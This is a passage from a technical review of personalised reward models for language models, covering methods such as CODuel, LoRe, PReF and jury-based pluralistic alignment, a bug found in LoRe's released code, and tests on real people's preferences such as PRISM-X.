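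CAPE's linear version has about 12,000 parameters and the reinforcement learning model has 8 billion, so model size wasn't the limiting factor. Bose and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the learned links between preferences, while choosing questions adaptively saved about one more question per interaction. But CAPE learned these links from complete profiles, whereas the reinforcement learning model had to infer them from a score at the end of each interaction. The result therefore shows the value of better training data as well as a better method. Complete profiles are easy to obtain for simulated users, but real people would have to answer questions about every criterion.

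### When users arrive one after another

An informative comparison may require showing the user a response they won't like. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) measure this drawback in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*. Their system starts with no preference data. Simulated students arrive one at a time, and each asks 24 questions. The system answers each question in two of six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples, and the student chooses between the two answers. The system's regret is the sum of how much worse each displayed answer is than the best available one.

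The CODuel method gives each student seven weights, one for each teaching style and one for a score of how well a style suits the question. Its prior for a new student's weights is a mixture of normal distributions fitted to earlier students' sessions, so the prior improves as more students use the system. A mixture represents a population with several distinct tastes better than a single average does.

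On three groups of new students, CODuel removed 44 to 48% of the avoidable regret that random pairs would cause. This was 54 to 57% of what the best seven weights for each student, chosen in hindsight, could achieve. The hindsight weights are available from the first question, an advantage no real system could have. A language model simulated the students' choices, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 74% and 73% of 204 comparisons. The two researchers agreed with each other on 69.6%, so the simulated choices were plausible, but real students might choose differently.

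### Asking a language model for the prior

When there are no earlier users to learn from, a language model can supply the prior. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) tested this on seven datasets of choices between products or means of transport. For example, the language model estimates how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour. The method converts this amount into weights on time and cost, uses them as the mean of a normal prior, and updates that prior with the traveller's choices.

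Before the first choice, the language model's prior gave predictions that were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those from an uninformed prior. The uninformed prior is a weak baseline because it doesn't include even the assumption that people prefer to pay less. On log-loss, which measures the quality of the predicted probabilities, the language model's prior did about as well as a prior fitted to survey answers from roughly 6 to 40 people. On accuracy, the equivalent number was at most about six people for all but one dataset.

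On most datasets, describing the user to the language model added little beyond a description of the task, so the prior consisted mainly of general knowledge about what people want. The language model was also badly overconfident. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each quantity, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold, so they set the prior's variance themselves.

For personal reward models, such a prior would probably be useful only at the very start. PRISM and Community Alignment each already include more than a thousand users, far more than the equivalent of 40 users. Learned basis functions also have no natural units, so a language model can't easily estimate how much weight a person gives each one.

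### Comparisons in the prompt or in the weights

Instead of estimating user weights, we could put the user's past comparisons in the reward model's prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained reward models to use such prompts, then swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in the past comparisons. The swapped labels describe a user with the opposite tastes, yet 85.95% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

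On one dataset with two types of simulated user, adding the comparisons raised accuracy on the training data from about 49% to between 97 and 99.8%, so the models were using them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before. A model could use such cues to recognise a user from the training data without learning anything from their choices, which wouldn't help with a new user.

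Their alternative, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training, stores the comparisons in a small part of the model's weights. In selected layers, the model represents a complete response by a list of numbers $k$, which it multiplies by a matrix $W_0$. For each of the user's comparisons, the method adjusts this matrix using the lists for the preferred and the rejected response:

$$W_u = W_0 + \eta \sum_j v\,(k_j^+ - k_j^-)^\top$$

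where $v$ is a direction computed from the reward head. When the adjusted model scores a new response with list $k$, the layer's output becomes

$$W_u k = W_0 k + \eta\, v \sum_j (k_j^+ - k_j^-)\cdot k$$

The sum is positive if the new response is more similar to the responses the user preferred than to those the user rejected. Reversing all the labels reverses its sign, so the update depends on which responses the user chose. Computing it takes no backpropagation, and scoring new responses is faster because the past comparisons no longer have to be in the prompt.

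The update resembles the inner loop of Meta Reward Modeling. Both methods take a step along the differences between preferred and rejected responses, then train the shared part of the model on predictions made after that step. But this update gives every comparison full weight, even if the model already predicted the user's choice. It also has no explicit shrinkage, so a hundred similar comparisons change the matrix ten times as much as ten do, and the learning rate $\eta$ has to suit the number of comparisons.

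Wang and colleagues report accuracy up to 5.85 percentage points above the best existing methods. The label-swapping test is a useful check for any personal reward model. If a model has learned a user's taste, reversing that user's answers should change many of its predictions, though not all, since people with opposite tastes in style may still agree on which answer is correct.

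## From a personal reward to a personal response, and what stays common to all

A personal reward model only scores responses, so the system still needs a way to produce ones that score well under the user's weights. Training a separate language model for each user would take far too much computation. Three methods avoid this and store only the $K$ user weights for each person. The system can pick the best of several finished responses, mix a few language models trained in advance, or steer the choice of each word. A soft prompt also needs no separate model, but it gives the language model a user embedding instead of a reward to maximize.

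### Picking from finished responses

In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the system shows the user the one with the highest $w_u\cdot\phi(x,y)$. The basis scores $\phi$ are the same for everyone, so if many users ask the same question, the system can reuse the responses and their scores and compute only $n$ weighted sums for each additional user.

Barreto and colleagues tested this on their simulated users with 13 likes and dislikes. Two Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, each wrote 20 responses to every test prompt. The reward-feature model, with 32 functions and weights fitted to 30 comparisons, picked one response, and the pooled reward model picked another. The response with the higher true score for that user won. The reward-feature model's pick won more often, and its share of wins grew as $n$ rose to 40.

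Some of this growth is automatic, because more candidates give the two reward models more chances to pick different responses. With one candidate, both must pick the same response, so every round is a draw. The consistent lead is better evidence than the growth, especially since the candidates came from different models than the training responses did.

Best-of-$n$ fails when no candidate suits the user. If only one response in 100 has the style a user wants, 40 samples have a 33% chance of including one. For a study with human volunteers, Shenfeld and colleagues therefore created a large pool of candidates by revising GPT-4o's response in random styles, such as formal and humorous. They then picked the revision that best matched each volunteer's weights. This method also works with models that a developer can't fine-tune, because it needs only their text.

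### Mixing models trained in advance

A developer can instead train one language model $\pi_k$ for each basis function. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model $\pi_0$, the best possible model for a reward $r$ multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the user weights sum to one, the best model for user $u$ is therefore

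$$\pi_u(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)\Big)\ \propto\ \prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_{u,k}}$$

This is a weighted geometric mean of the $K$ models. Suppose only two responses are possible, and one model gives the first response a probability of 90% while another gives it 20%. Their log-odds are 2.20 and $-1.39$. For a user with weights (0.75, 0.25), the weighted average is 1.30, which corresponds to a probability of 79%.

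Nobody can compute this product over all possible responses, so developers approximate it. They can combine the models' probabilities for each next word, which means running $K$ models at once, or average the models' parameters, which produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than any other. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that earlier work on averaging parameters assumed hand-chosen reward functions and preferences that users state themselves. Barreto and colleagues suggest passing the fitted weights to a method that can build a model for any weighted sum of rewards. Neither group tested mixing with learned reward functions.

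A single learned reward function need not match any human taste, so a language model trained to maximise it alone may write strange text. The exact formula would still combine such models correctly, but averaging their parameters may not. With a negative weight, averaging also moves the parameters away from a trained model, towards values never tried in training.

### Steering the choice of each word

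Guided decoding changes the next-word probabilities while the language model writes. A value network looks at the unfinished response and predicts the basis scores of the finished one. The system multiplies each possible next word's probability by $e^{w_u\cdot V/\beta}$, where $V$ is the list of predicted scores if the response continues with that word. The expected personal reward is a weighted sum of the expected basis scores, so one value network with $K$ outputs can serve every user. (An exact calculation would need the whole distribution of possible endings, and not just their average.)

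Suppose the original model gives one word a probability of 30% and the only alternative 70%. Choosing the first word should raise the final score on one basis function by 2 and lower it on another by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the first word's probability rises to 70% for a user with weights (0.9, 0.1) and falls to 18% for a user with weights (0.1, 0.9).

PReF used a method of this kind, value augmented sampling, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and simulated PRISM participants. A language model judge preferred PReF's responses to the original model's 76.7% of the time after five answers from the user and 80.2% after ten. When the model was instead given the instructions that participants had written for chatbots, its responses won 61.9% of the time.

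These win rates overstate the effect of personalising. PReF also learned from simulated answers, so it may partly have learned patterns specific to the simulating model. Optimising a pooled reward also improved on the original model, and PReF's win rate on PRISM was only about 10 percentage points higher than the pooled reward's.

Guided decoding adds a second source of error, because the value network can wrongly predict how an unfinished response will end. The method also needs the language model's next-word probabilities, which providers of commercial models often don't reveal in full.

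| Method | Needed besides the reward model | Work for each response |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | Nothing | Write and score $n$ full responses |
| Mixing next-word probabilities | $K$ trained language models | Run $K$ models for every word |
| Averaging parameters | $K$ trained language models | Merge once per user, then run one model |
| Guided decoding | A value network with $K$ outputs | Score the possible next words at every step |

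### Why a poor estimate does more harm here

Held-out pairwise accuracy measures errors on ordinary responses, but a system that searches for high scores tends to find unusual ones. Suppose a user cares only about conciseness, so their true weights on conciseness and flattery are (1, 0). After a few answers, the estimate is (1, 2). In the comparisons, two responses typically differ by 1 on conciseness and by only 0.1 on flattery. If these differences are normally distributed, the wrong weights still rank 94% of pairs correctly. But if the language model can write a response that scores 5 on flattery, the estimated reward rises by 10 while the true reward doesn't change, and would fall if the user disliked flattery.

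The estimate was poor because the comparisons hardly varied in flattery. Weights are least reliable in directions that a user's comparisons don't cover, and optimisation can push responses far in those directions. P-RLHF similarly produced empty summaries for users who had merely preferred the shorter of two.

The gap between estimated and true reward also widens as the search gets stronger. Suppose the true reward and the estimation error are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 1 across candidates. The best of four candidates by estimated reward then has an estimated reward 1.46 above average but a true reward only 0.73 above average. For the best of 40, the figures are 3.06 and 1.53. The overestimate roughly doubles, but the larger search still helps the user. It stops helping when the highest scores come mainly from errors that tend to accompany worse responses.

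For a language model tuned to the personal reward, we can see how the error depends on the data. Suppose the basis scores of ordinary responses are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. Optimising for estimated weights $\hat w$ then shifts the average basis scores by $\hat w/\beta$. If each weight has an independent error with mean zero and variance $V$, the expected gains are

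$$\text{estimated gain} = \frac{|w|^2 + KV}{\beta}, \qquad \text{true gain} = \frac{|w|^2}{\beta}$$

The difference, $KV/\beta$, grows with the number of basis functions and with the optimisation pressure, $1/\beta$, and shrinks as the user answers more questions. With eight basis functions, $V = 0.25$ and $|w|^2 = 2$, half of the apparent gain isn't real.

The size of the weights matters too. Doubling them has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so if they grew without limit after a few consistent answers, they would effectively switch off the penalty. Best-of-$n$ doesn't have this problem, because doubling all the weights doesn't change the order of the candidates.

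Shrinking the weights towards the population average reduces these errors. A system could also search less extensively for users who have answered few questions, or subtract a penalty from responses whose personal reward is uncertain. Barreto and colleagues ran their best-of-$n$ test only with 30 comparisons per user. With five, the personal model predicted choices less accurately than the pooled one.

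### The dispute over how far to personalise

Supporters of personalisation argue that no average can represent everyone fairly. Gârbacea appeals to Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no rule for combining individual rankings can satisfy several reasonable conditions at once. She concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to reward models, because they work with scores and probabilities.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a more direct result. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that standard training on pooled comparisons implicitly ranks responses by Borda count, which adds up how often each response beats the others. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for a total of 1.2. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for a total of 1.4. The pooled reward therefore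 puts B first, although most people prefer A to B. Without C, it would put A first. So the ranking of A and B depends partly on which other responses the developer included.

Gârbacea claims that personalising helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. This would be true if the system knew everyone's weights, but it has to estimate them. With nine comparisons from each new PersonalLLM user, PReF predicted choices less accurately than the pooled model. She answers the objection that most users are already satisfied by saying that these users have never tried a personal system and that high average satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how large the benefit would be.

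Critics worry that a system can follow a person's choices and still harm that person or others. Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the PRISM study, and three co-authors discussed the benefits and risks of personalisation in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* cites their work on the danger that extreme personalisation reinforces biases, creates echo chambers and increases polarisation.

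Personal reward models could plausibly cause some of these harms. A comparison records which response a user picked, but not whether it was good for them. If a user tends to pick responses that agree with them, the model will learn a positive weight on agreement, and best-of-$n$ will then favor candidates that agree with the user. If later comparisons include only responses selected this way, they will contain little evidence that the user has changed their mind. Gârbacea calls this danger value lock-in.

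The user weights are also a profile of the person. Gârbacea notes that seemingly harmless preferences can reveal someone's politics, health or sexual orientation. With best-of-$n$, the weights could stay on the user's device. The server would send all the candidates with their basis scores, and the device would pick one. Guided decoding on a server doesn't allow this, because the server needs the weights to choose each word.

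Gârbacea accepts these risks but considers them manageable. On manipulation, she replies that a pooled model also manipulates people, by making them more alike. This stretches the meaning of "manipulates". A pooled model may impose the majority's norms, but it can't select the argument most likely to persuade a particular person.

Gârbacea's paper offers little data that could settle the matter. It cites a gain of 15 to 30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks, but LaMP doesn't measure whether people are better off in the long run. It also cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. She takes this as evidence that pooled training suppresses diverse views, but gives no comparable figure for how much personal models would narrow them.

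### Keeping part of the reward fixed

Gârbacea proposes personalising only within limits. She considers style, tone, length, format and level of expertise safe to adapt. For value-laden topics and vulnerable users, she calls for transparency, user control and other safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to others should stay the same for everyone.

These categories describe responses, and learned basis functions may not match them. A function that rewards short answers may also reward leaving out a warning about a dangerous drug combination. Gârbacea also wants users to be able to inspect and correct their profiles, but a user would learn very little from eight weights on functions without fixed meanings, so a system would have to show how the weights change its responses.

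A hand-built function for safety, of the kind that Barreto and colleagues suggest, isn't enough on its own, because a user who often picks unsafe responses could get a negative weight on it. The weight has to be the same for everyone:

$$r_u(x,y) = c\,s(x,y) + w_u\cdot\phi(x,y)$$

where $s$ is the common safety score and $c$ its fixed weight. Even then, a large enough personal reward can outweigh the common term. LoRe's constraint on the weights helps here. If every basis score lies between $-1$ and 1, the personal rewards of two responses can differ by at most 2. A safety penalty above 2 will then always decide the matter. With unrestricted weights, no fixed penalty is certain to be large enough.

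A stricter option is to discard every response below a safety threshold and pick the remaining one with the highest personal reward. This is easy with best-of-$n$ because the candidates are complete. In guided decoding, the system would have to predict whether an unfinished response will become unsafe. Both options depend on an accurate safety score, since searching for high personal rewards may find unsafe responses that the score misses.

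### A jury of personal rewards

Freedman uses personal rewards to choose one response for everybody. Her pipeline, adaptive pluralistic alignment, has three stages:

1. The developer fits basis functions and user weights with LoRe or a similar method. Freedman drops LoRe's ban on negative weights.
2. Some of the personal reward models form a jury. For each prompt, the language model writes a varied set of candidates, every juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
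3. When society's values change, new participants answer some of the original questions. The developer fits their weights on the same basis functions and adds them to the pool of jurors.

The last stage is meant to avoid retraining everything whenever opinions shift. Freedman asks us to imagine that researchers had built a powerful AI in 1956 and permanently tied it to their own values.

Because only rankings count, a juror whose weights are ten times as large as another's has no extra influence. If the system averaged the personal rewards instead, people with large weights would dominate. Freedman's main voting rule is instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first-place votes. Language models often write several nearly identical responses, and instant runoff prevents these from splitting their supporters' votes.

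Freedman demonstrated the pipeline on simulated people, with six hand-picked moral concerns as the basis functions: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. She invented typical weights for people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The weights she estimated from their simulated comparisons put 86 to 91% of response pairs in the right order. This task is easier than LoRe's because the basis scores were known exactly.

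Juries of 30 then voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when all jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jury was split evenly between the centuries. On gender equality and marriage, plurality voting and instant runoff most often picked the 16th-century jury's favourite, while Borda count and Copeland's method picked the 20th-century one. The 16th-century jurors agreed with each other the most, which probably helped them under rules that count first places. Since Freedman chose the weights by hand, we can't infer from these results what people in those centuries would have wanted. But a developer's choice of voting rule may affect which group's favourite wins.

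Freedman also limits how far the jury can be from the current population. If the jury consists of everyone recruited in the last $\omega$ rounds, the distance between its distribution of preferences and the population's is at most

$$\text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

where $\delta$ is the most that the population can change between rounds. A longer window brings in more jurors but makes the jury more out of date. With six basis functions, halving the expected sampling error could take 32 times as many jurors or more. The estimation error is the average error in the jurors' fitted weights, after rescaling each juror's weights to length one. More jurors don't reduce it, so every juror still has to make enough comparisons.

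The bound covers only changes that the original basis functions can express. If people start to care about something new, the developer has to train new functions.

Freedman argues that a diverse jury would be hard to exploit, because a response has to satisfy many reward models at once. She didn't test this, and the argument is weaker because the jurors share basis functions. Their different weights protect against errors in estimating individual jurors, but not against errors in those functions. If one function scores flattery too highly, every juror with a positive weight on it will have the same error.

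### Disagreement without rater IDs

Personal reward models need to know who made each comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses only the share of people who preferred each response. It trains a small set of reward models $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_j$ that sum to one, and treats each model as a voter. The weighted share of votes for $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

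If 63% of people prefer the first response, models with about 63% of the weight should score it higher. The set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between the two shares is at most $\varepsilon$.

A small set of reward models can come close to perfect calibration. If we drew $k$ people at random and used their true rewards with equal weights, the expected squared error on a pair with a true share $p$ would be $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 reward models, the typical error is therefore at most about 10 percentage points, however large the population is. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so the method builds an approximate one. It trains each new reward model on the remaining errors, then readjusts all the weights.

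Pairwise calibration needs several people to judge each pair but doesn't need their IDs. LoRe can work with pairs that only one person has judged, as long as each person has judged several.

Without IDs, we can't tell which tastes occur together in the same person. Suppose people split evenly on two questions. Those who choose the first response to one question might all choose the first response to the other, or they might all choose the second. Half the people choose each response in both cases, so a calibrated set can include a combination of tastes that no real person has.

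In experiments on four datasets, including PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR, two to four reward models matched the shares better than any single voter could, and the gains levelled off at about six. A single voter is easy to beat because it must give one response the entire vote, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 63% share with one reward function. The advantage of the set is that its members rank responses differently, so each can lead to a different kind of response.

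The set may also contain extreme reward models, and a theorem allows the developer to remove them with some loss of calibration. But the theorem's guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. On MultiPref, another of the datasets, an average of 63% of annotators sided with the majority, so even the best single reward model disagrees with people at least 37% of the time. At that level, the guarantee after removing any outliers allows a typical error of more than 59 percentage points, while predicting an even split on every pair would never be off by more than 50.

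With the finished set of models, a developer can show users one response from each model, combine the responses into a consensus answer, or pick a model at random for each request. Random choice reproduces the population's diversity but doesn't depend on who is asking. The developer can also let users choose the model that suits them, though this limits them to a few ready-made viewpoints. The researchers keep the set small partly to avoid the echo chambers that closer tailoring might create.

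## What tests on real people's preferences show

A personal reward is worth its extra estimation error only if it predicts a person's choices better than the pooled reward does. Among the methods covered here, LoRe reports the largest gain on real people's unscripted choices. A later team that used LoRe's code as a baseline found an error in it that puts this gain in doubt.

### LoRe's published accuracy

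Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with four alternatives on the same frozen embeddings: the untuned Skywork reward model that produces the embeddings, a pooled reward model, variational preference learning and PAL. They repeated each experiment 20 times with different random splits. The average accuracies for unseen users were:

| Dataset | Untuned | Pooled | Variational preference learning | PAL | LoRe |
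|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 76.1% | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | 77.8% | 87.2% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| PersonalLLM, near-uniform | 83.7% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen user | 57.3% | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user | 57.3% | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
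| PRISM | 57.3% | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

In the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, each simulated user's preferences almost exactly match those of one of ten reward models. The pooled model still does well there, probably because each comparison pairs the user's highest-scored response out of eight with the lowest-scored one. The ten reward models often agree on such easy pairs.

On TL;DR, LoRe's lead over the pooled model shrank from 6.2 to 2.4 points when each of the 20 seen workers supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100. The extra data raised the pooled model's accuracy by 4.3 points and LoRe's by only 0.5. With 100 comparisons per worker, the pooled model had 2,000 comparisons to fit 4,096 weights, so part of LoRe's lead may come from the pooled model having too little data.

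On PRISM, PAL correctly predicted 70.8% of choices for users seen in training but only 59.0% for unseen users, and variational preference learning dropped from 64.6% to 58.2%. LoRe scored 71.0% for both groups, although it had fewer than four comparisons on average to estimate each unseen user's weights.

### An error in the released code

Eldagla and colleagues ran the public LoRe code and found that it stored the preferred response as plain text but the rejected one as a Python list, so the rejected text reached the language model wrapped in brackets, quotation marks and commas. A reward head could pick the preferred response just by choosing the one without brackets, and the held-out pairs contained the same clue. All the basis functions converged on the one direction that detected this clue.

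Held-out accuracy was about 98% when the two responses were formatted differently. Eldagla and colleagues then formatted both responses the same way and dropped the 151 turns, out of 12,999, that had no rejected response. Accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than that of the untuned reward model.

They don't specify which of LoRe's published tables the error affects. They write that LoRe's researchers, in private correspondence, attributed the higher published accuracies to it. The drop to 59% is evidently on PRISM, since the untuned model scores 59.0% there and the team had to recompute its PRISM embeddings because of the error. Their account doesn't connect the error to the PersonalLLM or TL;DR results.

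It is also unclear how the error could have produced the published PRISM figures. If the brackets had been in that data, LoRe should have scored about 98%, not 71%. A pooled reward head on the same embeddings could have detected the brackets just as easily, but it scored 61%. Perhaps the published experiment used a different version of the code, or the error affected it less directly. Readers can't check the private correspondence, so the ten-point gain should count as unconfirmed until someone reruns the experiment on clean data.

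Eldagla and colleagues also fixed code that loaded a column of weights from inside the network's last block instead of the pretrained reward head. The code used this vector as the untuned baseline and as an anchor for the basis functions. The published tables may not be affected by this error, because their untuned scores on PRISM, 57.3% and 58.8%, are close to what the correct head achieves.

Meta Reward Modeling and variational reward factorization reported much smaller gains for unseen PRISM users, of 0.7 and 1.4 points.

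### Removing the personal part

Reward Basis Decomposition keeps personal deviations separate from the shared weights, so Eldagla and colleagues could set every deviation to zero after training and measure the change in accuracy. They did this with 200 Community Alignment annotators, using 20% of the conversation turns for tuning and another 20% for testing.

The untuned reward model predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices, Reward Basis Decomposition about 67%, and LoRe, with the corrected code, about 61%. LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training pairs, so it had mostly memorised them. It had no regularisation penalty, while Reward Basis Decomposition had two carefully tuned ones. The six-point gap between LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition is therefore better evidence of the effect of penalties than of the effect of LoRe's restriction on the weights.

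Setting all the deviations to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so the whole improvement over the untuned model came from the population direction. A penalty on the deviations could have suppressed real differences, but the team got the same result with weaker penalties and with none. The deviations also didn't help for the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs, or for the 37 with at least 250.

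For new users, they learned the shared part from 140 annotators and fitted only the deviations of the other 60. The population direction alone predicted 66.6% of these users' choices:

| Pairs from each new user | Accuracy with a personal deviation | Change from the population direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
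| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

Adaptation didn't help at any of these sizes, and its average effect was always slightly negative. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a reward direction fitted to another user chosen at random predicted a person's choices about as well as one fitted to that person.

These tests remove the deviations only after training, so they don't show whether the deviations helped the model learn a better population direction. On PRISM, the population direction scored 63.3%, while an ordinary logistic regression with one direction for everyone scored 57.6%. The penalties may explain this difference, but the deviations may also have accounted for choices that would otherwise have distorted the population direction. Finding out would require training the same model with the same penalties but no deviations.

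### Whether the method could have found personal tastes

A null result means little if the method can't detect personal tastes, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on the 60 simulated personas whose tastes they had constructed. On one split of this data, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while a direction fitted to each persona predicted 91%. Over four runs, a persona's own direction was on average 40 points more accurate than another persona's, whereas for real annotators the difference was about zero.

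They also added an artificial preference to PRISM's real embeddings. They split users into two groups with opposite preferences along one direction, removed any existing preference along it, and shifted the embedding differences to match the new preferences. With 15 pairs per user, held-out accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The fitted personal directions scored 88%, compared with 57% for a single direction shared by everyone.

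So 15 pairs can be enough, but the planted signal was very strong. The weaker of the two strengths Eldagla and colleagues tested moved each embedding difference by half the length of a typical difference. If real differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, any one direction would carry about 1/64 of that length, and the planted signal would then be about 32 times as strong as an ordinary one. Testing several weaker signals would show where the method stops working. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't rule out weaker or differently encoded preferences, and that they tested only one backbone and one class of reward model.

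### How small a gain the data could reveal

Over all 15,754 held-out PRISM pairs, the standard error of the accuracy falls from 0.13, its value for one user with 15 pairs, to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{15{,}754}}\approx 0.004$$

Pairs from the same turn share the same winning response, which could make the margin of error up to 50% larger. Even so, chance can't explain a ten-point gain like LoRe's.

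When two models are tested on the same pairs, their accuracies can differ only because of the pairs on which they disagree. If they disagree on a share $q$ of $n$ pairs and each is right equally often, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{q/n}$. With $q = 0.1$, the standard error is 0.25 points on PRISM and 0.33 points on the 9,010 held-out pairs from Community Alignment. These tests should therefore detect an average gain of one point, but could easily miss a gain of 0.2 points.

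The data can't identify which individuals benefit. Suppose a personal and a pooled model are equally good and disagree on four of each user's 15 pairs. By chance, the personal model will be right on all four for about one user in 16. About 64 of PRISM's 1,029 seen users would then seem to gain 27 percentage points of accuracy from personalisation.

### Why the personal part might add so little

PRISM participants each judged different items, so researchers can't measure their disagreement directly, as Jha notes in *Whose Gold?* (2026). If one person asks about religion and another about cooking, a pooled model can learn what people who ask about each topic tend to like. It may then predict both people's preferences well without knowing who they are.

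People who judge the same items often disagree. Jha analysed MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts gave different labels on about half the comparisons, counting a tie as a separate label. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

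A single reward function must be wrong for one group on each of those reversed items. If the groups count equally, knowing the group could raise accuracy on the unanimous items by at most 4.6 points. The possible gain on other items may be larger, because the unanimous items are probably easier than average and individuals also differ within each group. The figure is still useful for judging claims about personalisation, because many comparisons have a response that nearly everyone prefers.

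Inconsistent answers also limit how accurately a personal model can predict someone's choices. Suppose a person picks their usual favorite in 80% of comparisons. If they answered the same question twice, their answers would match only 68% of the time, and even a perfect model of their tastes would predict just 80% of their choices.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such inconsistency in PRISM. They found 683 cases in which one participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these cases (20%). One participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello" on different occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

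They then classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges. In 57% of cases, they judged that the participant had no real preference, as with the greeting. In 32%, the participant seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, depending on which aspect of the answer came to mind. They attributed most of the rest to mistakes in doing the task.

These cases concern ratings, and comparisons may be more consistent, because a participant in a generous mood may rate every response 30 points higher and still prefer the same one. The paper also reports that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. A few consistent annotators may have contributed many of the pairs, or the median may include only annotators with at least one inconsistency.

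A personal reward model could mistake noise in someone's ratings for a permissive attitude. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. They interpret this as a systematic bias, but random clicking could also produce lower ratings. Someone who clicked at random would average about 50, which would seem lenient compared with people who rate dangerous prompts near 100.

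Another possibility is that the frozen embeddings don't contain the relevant differences. The population direction also depends on the dataset. When Eldagla and colleagues applied the direction learned from PRISM to Community Alignment, it scored 59.8%, below the untuned model's 63.6%. So the shared preference partly reflects who the participants were, what they asked and which responses they saw.

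Too little data could explain the result on PRISM, but it explains the result on Community Alignment less well, because annotators with hundreds of pairs didn't benefit there either. Those annotators may have had similar preferences among the responses they compared. The team used only English conversations, which may have removed some of the differences between countries. A better test would include annotators from all five countries, use the prompts that many of them judged, and fine-tune the embeddings to distinguish users.

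### Asking the original participants

*PRISM-X* avoids some of these problems by adapting the language model itself and letting people judge new responses. In September 2025, about two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which:

- The untuned model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.
- The pooled model was the same Llama model after ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM comparisons.
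- The personal model used P-RLHF, with a learned prefix of ten vectors for each participant.
- The prompted model received a description of the participant. Depending on the condition, this contained either demographic facts or also a summary of their preferences written by GPT-4o, and the model had 8 or 70 billion parameters.

Each participant had four rounds of conversation, one on each of the original study's three themes and one on a new topic, their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening message, saw all four models' responses and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them and stating how much they would pay for each.

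After the first response, participants picked the personal model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the untuned model 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. Compared with the untuned model, the results were:

| Measure | Prompted | Pooled | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the favourite first response | × 0.80 | × 1.31 | × 1.46 |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | × 0.8 | × 1.6 | × 1.7 |
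| Rating out of 100 | −3.6 | +4.3 | +5.8 |
| Hypothetical weekly payment | −$0.22 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 |

Pooled training accounted for about three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings. Personalisation added 1.46 points, which remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. After correction, the differences in first choices and in payment fell just short of significance, and the difference in final rankings was far from significant. Based on the estimated odds, a participant choosing between only the personal and the pooled model would pick the personal one about 53% of the time.

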